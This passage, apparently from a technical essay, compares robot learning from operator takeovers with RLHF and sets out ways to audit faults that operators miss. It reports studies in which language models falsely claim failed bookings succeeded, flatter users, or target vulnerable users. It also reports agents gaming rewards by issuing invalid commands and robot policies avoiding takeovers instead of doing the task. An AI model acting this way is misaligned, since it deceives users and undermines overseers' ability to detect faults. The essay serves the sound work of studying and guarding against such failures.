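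In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They usually gave a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped making false claims but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

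In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior only in users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2% of users. It identified them from their background information. With so few vulnerable users, scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. Because the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in one of their four tasks unrealistic, the experiments show that such behavior can arise but not how common it would be.

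More recently, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained a model on conversations with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of these people that they were not in the wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training raised this share by 3 to 4 points, while training without such users left it unchanged.

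The model was about as good as before at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who were not, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this rise, which was 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal during training, the model almost always sided with users who wanted validation and became stricter with everyone else.

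A robot with several operators could respond in either way. Suppose half the operators stop the arm for crooked glasses and half don't. If the policy can't tell who is on duty, the average penalty for a crooked glass is half what the strict operators alone would give, and the policy may get less careful with everyone. If the operators use different control devices, the policy might learn to be careful only with the strict operators. None of the robot studies described so far tested this.

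A coding agent has behaved much like a robot that avoids takeovers by skipping its task. Cursor, which makes a code editor, initially discarded training examples in which its agent, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits.

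### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It says the user ratings probably made the problem worse, but it does not isolate their effect from that of the other changes.

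User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The trial relied on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A robotics company would make the same mistake if it trained a policy to reduce takeovers and then approved it because takeovers had fallen.

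Other evidence suggests that training on human approval is not the main source of flattery in language models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure flattery at each training stage of three open models. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after that stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came during training on automatically verifiable rewards.

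All three models learned directly from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so these results don't show what happens when a model keeps optimizing against a reward model or live ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but that the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result showing how optimization against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preferences, so even a small bias can grow.

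The demonstrations used to train a robot's prior policy correspond to those example answers, so engineers would need to test that policy before attributing a hidden fault to the takeover penalty.

### How takeovers differ from ratings

An operator judges the robot while it moves. The evaluators in the reading experiment made many errors even with three minutes per answer. An operator may have only a second or two and can't pause the robot to think, so faults are easier to miss. But the operator sees how the robot does the task as well as the result, and a takeover shows roughly when the problem occurred, while a rating usually covers a whole answer. Takeovers can therefore give a more precise signal than ratings for faults that are visible in the motion.

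In ordinary RLHF, a rater compares two answers and has to choose one. An empty answer loses almost every comparison with a useful one, so a language model has little reason to do nothing. A robot operator, by contrast, gives no feedback except by taking over, so an idle arm gets the same reward as a successful one unless the operator objects to idleness. The risk that the policy will skip its task is therefore greater for robots that learn only from takeovers.

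The same default also limits what a robot can gain by impressing people. The highest reward is for never being stopped, so a policy that people take over in 1% of episodes can gain at most 0.01 more per episode. The worry is therefore weaker for robots whose takeovers are already rare. A reward model's score, by contrast, can keep rising as a language model's answers become more flattering.

When people compare two answers from a language model, choosing either one takes the same effort, so effort alone does not bias the comparison. With a robot, only stopping it takes effort, so operators who are unsure will tend to let it continue. These errors are systematic, which strengthens the worry that the policy will learn to avoid takeovers instead of behaving well.

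Robots usually train on much less data than language models. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 12,800 conversations, whereas the Berkeley group's robot arm learned to insert a peg in at most 240 attempts. A language model's training data also includes many human excuses and arguments, while a policy trained on a few demonstrations has a narrow range of behavior to draw on. Both differences make a robot less likely to discover a new way to fool its operator.

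They offer less protection against faults the robot already has. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training, and suggest their method was good at picking up small changes in the model's initial answers that brought better ratings.

Williams and colleagues point out that a language model usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can exploit them only in ways that work on average across the whole group. But a single person often supervises a robot throughout its training, so the policy can adapt to that operator's blind spots without identifying the operator. The resulting behavior may look worse to the next operator.

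Physical damage may also appear only after the episode. A cracked glass might break in the dishwasher a week later, and by then nobody knows which episode caused the crack. Bad advice can do delayed harm too. OpenAI's earlier account of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. But physical results can be easier to check than advice. A person who examines the glass can find the crack no matter how smoothly the robot moved, while people may disagree about whether advice was good.

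### Optimizing against predicted takeovers

Robot training resembles RLHF more closely when it uses a learned takeover predictor. In WHIRL, for example, a network predicts whether the operator will be in control at the next step, much as a reward model predicts which answer a person would choose. The policy is then optimized against an estimate of the operator's behavior, which is only a proxy for good behavior. RLIF doesn't use such an estimate, because every penalty comes from a person who took over.

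A predictor can also score thousands of possible actions without anyone present, whereas an operator can supervise only so many episodes in a day. Suppose the predictor's training data contain no approaches from behind the rack, and it gives them a 5% chance of a takeover when a real operator would stop 60%. The policy will shift toward those approaches, and it will keep exploiting the error unless an operator is watching and their takeovers supply the missing data.

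High accuracy on past policies does not rule this out. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar predictor for chatbots, a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of those reactions across ten past updates. The model's developers still combine it with checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

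WHIRL limits the danger by keeping the operator present during training, predicting only one step, and reducing the prediction's influence in unfamiliar situations. The Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues was closer to RLHF, and no person was checking each action by the time the Road Runner agent exposed the gap in the classifier.

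## Using takeovers as evidence and checking behavior by other means

A learning algorithm can treat a takeover as evidence of what the operator wants, rather than as a penalty, and train the robot to pursue that. Suppose the operator stops an arm that is about to lower a glass onto the edge of the rack. RLIF lowers the value of the actions that led to the takeover. An algorithm that infers goals might instead estimate that the operator wants glasses to stay intact. That estimate also applies behind the rack, where the operator can't see a collision, so the robot gains nothing by moving there.

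This works only if the estimate is right, which depends on how the algorithm interprets the times when the operator does nothing.

### Takeovers as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe human feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into robot behavior, so that the algorithm can compare the options by reward. With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot's motion up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the motion the robot was going to carry out. The model assumes that the person usually picks the better option:

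P(stop) = exp(β r(stopped)) / [exp(β r(stopped)) + exp(β r(continued))],

where r is the total reward of a motion and β is how reliably the person chooses. This is the same formula as for a rater who compares two answers from a language model. When the operator steers, the options are all the corrections they could have made, so the one they chose carries more information than a stop.

The algorithm then updates its probability distribution over r with Bayes' rule. Suppose an arm sets glasses down hard, and the algorithm starts with a 50% probability that this is harmless and a 50% probability that it is harmful. Compared with stopping, continuing is worth 1 if the motion is harmless and −1 if it is harmful. With β = 2, the operator does nothing 88% of the time if the motion is harmless and 12% of the time if it is harmful. One episode without a stop therefore raises the probability of harmlessness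 to 88%, and three such episodes raise it to 99.8%.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), by Spencer and colleagues, turns the same idea into constraints. It learns a cost Q(s,a) for each action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Each recording adds constraints of the following kinds:

- Q(s,a) ≤ B for the robot's actions that did not lead to a takeover
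- Q(s,a) > B for the robot's last actions before a takeover
- Q(s, operator's action) < Q(s, any other action) while the operator is steering

EIL sets the threshold B to 0. Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. If an action that nobody stopped has a cost of 0.3, the loss is 0.3, but any cost below 0 gives a loss of 0. EIL therefore does not rank the actions that the operator accepted. Jeon and colleagues' formula also reduces to inequalities when β is very large, because a perfectly reliable person always picks the best option.

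Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy produced during training has an expected loss of at most ε + γ, where ε is the average loss of the best single set of parameters, chosen in hindsight, and γ shrinks toward zero with more rounds. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The loss is also computed from the takeover labels, so the bound limits violations of the operator's judgments but doesn't cover faults the operator missed.

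The EIL paper also gives a small task in which HG-DAgger fails. The learner can turn toward a bad state or away from it, and the expert takes over whenever the learner reaches the bad state. HG-DAgger can copy the expert's recovery perfectly and still turn toward the bad state every time, because it never learns from the step before the takeover, which EIL labels as bad.

In their real-world test, Spencer and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn right without hitting anything. One person supervised it and tried to intervene as consistently as possible.

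| Method | Expert samples until no collisions | All samples until no collisions | Jerkiness of steering after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL needed more of the expert's time than HG-DAgger here, although it had needed less in simulation. Its benefit was smoother driving. HG-DAgger learned only from recoveries, which tend to be abrupt, and the car weaved. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches when the expert had not taken over.

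How much the method learns from those stretches depends on the operator. In simulation, a very lenient expert gave the car almost no information, and it failed to learn. In a racing game, an automated expert often scored similar-looking states very differently, which capped the performance of both EIL and HG-DAgger.

EIL is closer to a takeover penalty than its constraints may suggest, because its stated goal is a robot good enough that the expert doesn't have to step in. If an arm cracks a glass and nobody notices, EIL labels the action as good enough, and RLIF gives it the maximum reward of 0. When operators react late, such labels can lead to bad behavior, as with the car that drove fast and crashed in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

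### Modeling when people take over

Korkmaz and Bıyık go further in MILE and model the operator's decision itself. Their operator can't see the robot's next action in advance, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s,a_h) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c).

Here a_h is the action the operator would take, a′ is the robot's action as the operator imagines it, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If a_h is better than a′ by 2, the probability of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%, when c is 1, and Φ(−1), or 16%, when c is 3.

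Q is unknown, but MILE can work without it by assuming that the operator chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). The difference between the values of two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. MILE substitutes the robot's policy for the operator's and adds a second network to model what the operator expects the robot to do. It trains both so that the formula predicts when takeovers occurred and, with equal weight, trains the policy to predict what the operator did during them. The policy is therefore an estimate of how the operator would act, and the objective does not reward it for being taken over less.

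In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods, including RLIF, HG-DAgger and Sirius, on four tasks with 15 episodes of data each. But the simulated operators took over according to MILE's own formula, which favors MILE. A test with a human operator is more informative. In that test, a real robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole, starting from a policy that could not do it. After four rounds of three episodes each, MILE reached 80% success, while the imitation methods barely improved.

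Korkmaz and Bıyık also recorded ten people supervising this arm. Their formula predicted takeovers better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no takeover. That baseline was right in most cases, because the participants were in control only about 30 to 40% of the time.

The paper acknowledges that the model is incomplete. It uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes that the operator knows how the robot tends to behave. It also uses a single hand-tuned value of c for each task, so the cost of a takeover is the same whether the gripper is empty or holding a full pan of soup.

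### Takeovers as preferences

Two methods from 2026 treat a takeover only as evidence that the operator preferred their own action to the robot's in that state. Both also use a reward for completing the task, so takeovers don't have to define the task.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the operator's action a_p and the rejected robot action a_w at each takeover step. They then add a term to the policy's loss:

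β(s) × (distance from the policy's action to a_p − distance from the policy's action to a_w).

Minimizing OHP-RL's preference loss moves the policy toward the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s), a learned number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this preference in each state. At takeovers, training moves the gate toward σ(Q(s,a_p) − Q(s,a)), where a_p is the operator's action and a is the current policy's. The preference therefore weakens if the policy's action comes to have a higher Q-value than the operator's. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate toward 0, so the policy learns from the task reward there and OHP-RL doesn't count the absence of a takeover as approval.

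One task was to press a bell from above. Without the preferences, the policy rushed to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. Mo and colleagues tested the final policies without human help. The table shows success rates for OHP-RL and some comparison methods. SILRI trains the policy partly to imitate the operator, and HACO uses no task reward.

| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI | HIL-SERL | HACO |
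|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 4% |

When Mo and colleagues removed the ordinary reinforcement learning from the policy's training and kept the preferences, success on the bell task fell to 34%. Preferences from takeovers indicate which of two actions was better when something was going wrong, but they leave most of the task unspecified.

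OHP-RL's performance also dropped less when corrections were crude. In one test on the sandbag, the operator only moved the robot away from danger and did not guide it toward the goal. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%.

The other method addresses a side effect of rescues. If the robot blunders, the operator fixes the problem and the episode ends in success, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the blunder some of the credit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct this with a method called PACT. They first train a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is done. If that estimate drops noticeably before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch as suspect. It then compares two values at the moment of the takeover:

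A = max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, operator's action), 0).

A is positive only if the robot's action has a higher estimated value than the operator's. If the estimates are 0.7 and 0.5, A is 0.2. PACT then lowers the target value of the last suspect action by 0.2 and that of the first by about 0.01, because the earliest actions are less likely to have caused the problem. Once the robot's action no longer has the higher estimate, A is 0 and a takeover doesn't lower the target values further, whereas RLIF's penalty still applies.

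On five real tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and training time from 81 to 63 minutes. But PACT corrects only stretches that precede a takeover. If an arm cracks a glass unnoticed and then places it in the rack, the action that cracked it keeps full credit for the success. Even if the operator takes over later, PACT may not mark that action, because the task was still progressing when it happened.

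### When the model of the operator is wrong

Inferring goals from takeovers solves one problem with a takeover penalty, because the robot no longer has an incentive to avoid the operator as such. But the algorithm still has to account for why the operator did nothing. The earlier example assumed that the operator saw each glass land and could have stopped the arm. The table again starts from 50% and shows the probability the algorithm should assign if either assumption is false.

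| Operator | No stop if harmless | No stop if harmful | Belief in "harmless" after one episode without a stop | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every impact and can stop the arm | 88% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Notices 10% of impacts | 99% | 91% | 52% | 56% |
| Can't see the impacts | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the operator can't see the impacts, the lack of a takeover is no evidence of whether they find them acceptable. An algorithm that still uses the first row will, after three episodes, assign a probability of almost 1 to cracking glasses being acceptable. The robot will then crack them because its estimate of what the operator wants is wrong, and the owner will end up with broken glasses, just as under a takeover penalty.

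Assuming the wrong takeover cost has a similar effect. For example, the robot's action might be either as good as the operator's or worse by 2, with both equally likely beforehand. Under the MILE formula, if taking over is easy (c = 1), the operator does nothing 84% of the time when the action is good and 16% of the time when it is bad, so doing nothing raises the probability of a good action from 50% to 84%. If the arm is holding the soup and c is really 3, the operator does nothing almost every time when the action is good and 84% of the time when it is bad, so the probability should rise only to 54%. An algorithm that assumes c = 1 everywhere will still raise it to 84%, making it overconfident where the operator was most reluctant to take over.

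In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied errors of this kind for demonstrations. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

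They then ran simulations in small grid worlds with lava, where the robot was wrong about which demonstrations the human could give. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, so many errors did no harm. The average loss was at most 0.23 for all types but one. It was 2.06 when the human couldn't give the best demonstration but the robot assumed they could, and the human also had options the robot didn't know about. In the worst of these cases, the human chose the worst demonstration in the robot's assumed set, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

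Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. This is poor advice for takeovers, where the operator often has only two options, stopping the robot and letting it continue. If the pan will tip before the operator can gain control, the only real option is to let the robot continue. An algorithm that assumes the operator could also have stopped it will wrongly infer that the operator preferred the spill to a stop.

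A better model would include both missing factors:

P(takeover) = v(s,a) × Φ(value gap − c(s)),

where v(s,a) is the probability that the operator notices what the robot is doing, and the takeover cost c(s) can vary by state. But takeover records alone can't separate these quantities. Suppose the operator stops a certain motion 8% of the time. With c = 1, this fits a serious fault (a gap of 2) that they notice one time in ten. It fits equally well a motion that they always notice and consider slightly better than their own (a gap of −0.38). More recordings would measure the 8% more precisely without showing which explanation is right. A prior policy, which RIFT uses to fill in what takeovers leave out, doesn't settle the matter either if the demonstrations contain the same fault. Someone has to examine what the robot did.

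### Checks that do not depend on takeovers

The simplest check is to run the robot with the takeover controls disabled and count how often it completes the task, as Yin and colleagues did for WHIRL. An emergency stop can remain, as long as each use counts as a failure. A robot that stands still scores 0%. Of the four glass-loading policies in the example, the careful one would complete 90% of episodes without a fault, while the one with hard-to-see faults and the one with hard-to-stop faults would each complete 70%. This test ranks the policies correctly, unlike their takeover rates.

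The check depends on judging success accurately. If a camera program only checks for a glass in the slot, it counts a cracked glass as a success. The test can also be expensive, because no operator steps in to prevent damage. Engineers can use cheap glasses or pans of water, provided the robot handles them as it would the usual objects.

Reviewing recordings can reveal faults that a success count misses. Reviewers can slow the video down, watch from a second camera and take as long as they need. They should not know which policy they are watching. The episodes must be a random sample, because a company that reviews only the episodes with takeovers will see none of the 276 uncorrected faults that the policy with hard-to-see faults commits in 1,000 episodes.

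How many recordings to review depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in a share p of episodes and reviewers catch a share d of those, the chance of finding at least one in n episodes is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the required numbers are:

| Episodes with the fault | Share that reviewers catch | Episodes to review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 5% | 80% | 74 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
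| 1% | 80% | 373 |

At thirty seconds per episode, 59 recordings take half an hour to watch at normal speed and 299 take two and a half hours, which is little work compared with supervising the training. If 59 episodes contain no fault, a true fault rate of 5% is unlikely, but a fault that occurs in 1% of episodes would go unseen in more than half of such reviews. These figures hold only if the episodes are independent and come from the same policy, so the engineers need a new sample after further training.

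If reviewers can't see a fault, d is 0 and no number of recordings is enough. Hairline cracks, for example, may not show up on any video, so someone has to inspect the glasses afterward, perhaps by running them through a dishwasher. They should also inspect the glasses before the robot handles them, or they may blame the robot for old cracks. If the glasses are numbered, reviewers can trace each crack to an episode and check whether the operator intervened. The recordings are still needed because inspection misses dangerous motions that happened to do no damage.

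### Takeovers per audited fault

An audit also makes it possible to measure how well takeovers track faults. Take a random sample of episodes, count every fault in them, including those the operator corrected, and calculate

takeovers per audited fault = faults that led to a takeover / all faults found.

Takeovers without a fault must stay out of the numerator. If the careful policy's operator also took over as a precaution and its takeover rate rose to 11.8%, including those takeovers would give a meaningless ratio of 118%. For the four invented policies, a perfect audit would find:

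| Policy | Takeover rate (episodes) | Episodes with a fault | Takeovers per audited fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.3% | 10% | 73% |
| Hard-to-see faults | 2.4% | 30% | 8% |
| Hard-to-stop faults | 4.9% | 30% | 16% |
| Standing still | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The policies with low takeover rates also have low ratios, which suggests that their takeover rates are a poor measure of their faults. The ratio doesn't show whether operators missed the faults or saw them and chose not to take over, so the company would still have to ask the operators.

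The ratio should also be read alongside the fault rate. In an earlier example, a policy started with visible faults in 20% of episodes and hidden ones in 10%, which gives a ratio of 51%. The ratio drops to 8% whether training fixes the visible faults or turns them into hidden ones, but the audit finds faults in 10% of episodes in the first case and 30% in the second. A falling ratio shows that takeovers have become a worse measure of faults, and only the fault rate shows whether the robot has improved. Calculating the ratio separately for each kind of fault makes this easier to see, because the ratio for cracks stays low throughout.

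A moderate sample can detect large differences in the share of faults that lead to a takeover. In 100 audited episodes, the careful policy might have 10 faults and 7 takeovers, which gives a 95% interval of 35 to 93% for that share. The policy with hard-to-see faults might have 30 faults and 2 takeovers, for an interval of 1 to 22%, which doesn't overlap the first. But 5 takeovers for 30 hard-to-stop faults give an interval of 6 to 35%, which overlaps the one for hard-to-see faults, so 100 episodes can't reliably distinguish a share of 8% from one of 16%.

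The result is too favorable if reviewers miss the same faults as the operator. Suppose they count every fault the operator stopped but find only 10% of the others. The ratio for the policy with hard-to-see faults would then appear to be 47% instead of 8%. Inspecting the glasses or using a camera on the other side of the rack guards against this better than having a second person watch the same view.

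### What a falling takeover rate can establish

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why these separate measurements matter. It trains robots with a reward of 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the action just before a takeover. It starts from the premise that people are inconsistent about when they take over. Two operators watched 100 recordings of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

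The same action can lead to a penalty on one occasion and not on another. GAINS predicts the whole range of an action's possible returns, whereas most methods predict only the average. During training, the robot considers several actions and chooses the one with the best predicted returns in the worse part of its range. This favors actions that are unlikely to lead to a takeover or a safety violation.

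In Zhang and colleagues' four simulated tasks, the share of steps under human control fell during training for every method. They interpret this as less reliance on people and better performance, and they say that GAINS's share, the lowest of all, suggests "fully autonomous task completion". Their own success data show that this measure could not have established that. On a box-pushing task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials, and they report that it led the four other methods by 44% to 75%. If these are percentage points, the other methods succeeded in only 19% to 50% of trials, although their share of steps under human control had also fallen.

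A comparison in the appendix gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues had given RLIF a success reward to make the comparison with other methods fair, but they also ran it with its original reward, based only on takeovers, on a cabinet-opening task. Both versions did about equally well for the first 3,000 training steps, and then the original version got rapidly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to guide it toward the goal. This resembles the lander that stayed away from the ground, except that here a person decided when to step in and a trained expert policy supplied the corrections. The comparison covers only one task, and they did not test their explanation separately.

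The claim that GAINS learned to do its tasks rests on better evidence than the takeover rate, because an operator's failure to step in can't inflate the results. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials without human help at each evaluation and used fixed rules to judge success. They averaged the results over three training runs and counted safety violations separately. In another 100 trials per task, they disturbed the robot partway through, and it recovered and finished 80.3% of the time on average.

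The evidence from real robots is weaker. GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success within an hour. Zhang and colleagues calculated success over the latest ten training episodes and counted every episode with a takeover as a failure. A robot that avoided takeovers without completing the task would still have scored badly. But ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, and the success rate doesn't show whether the robot damaged the USB port while inserting the plug.
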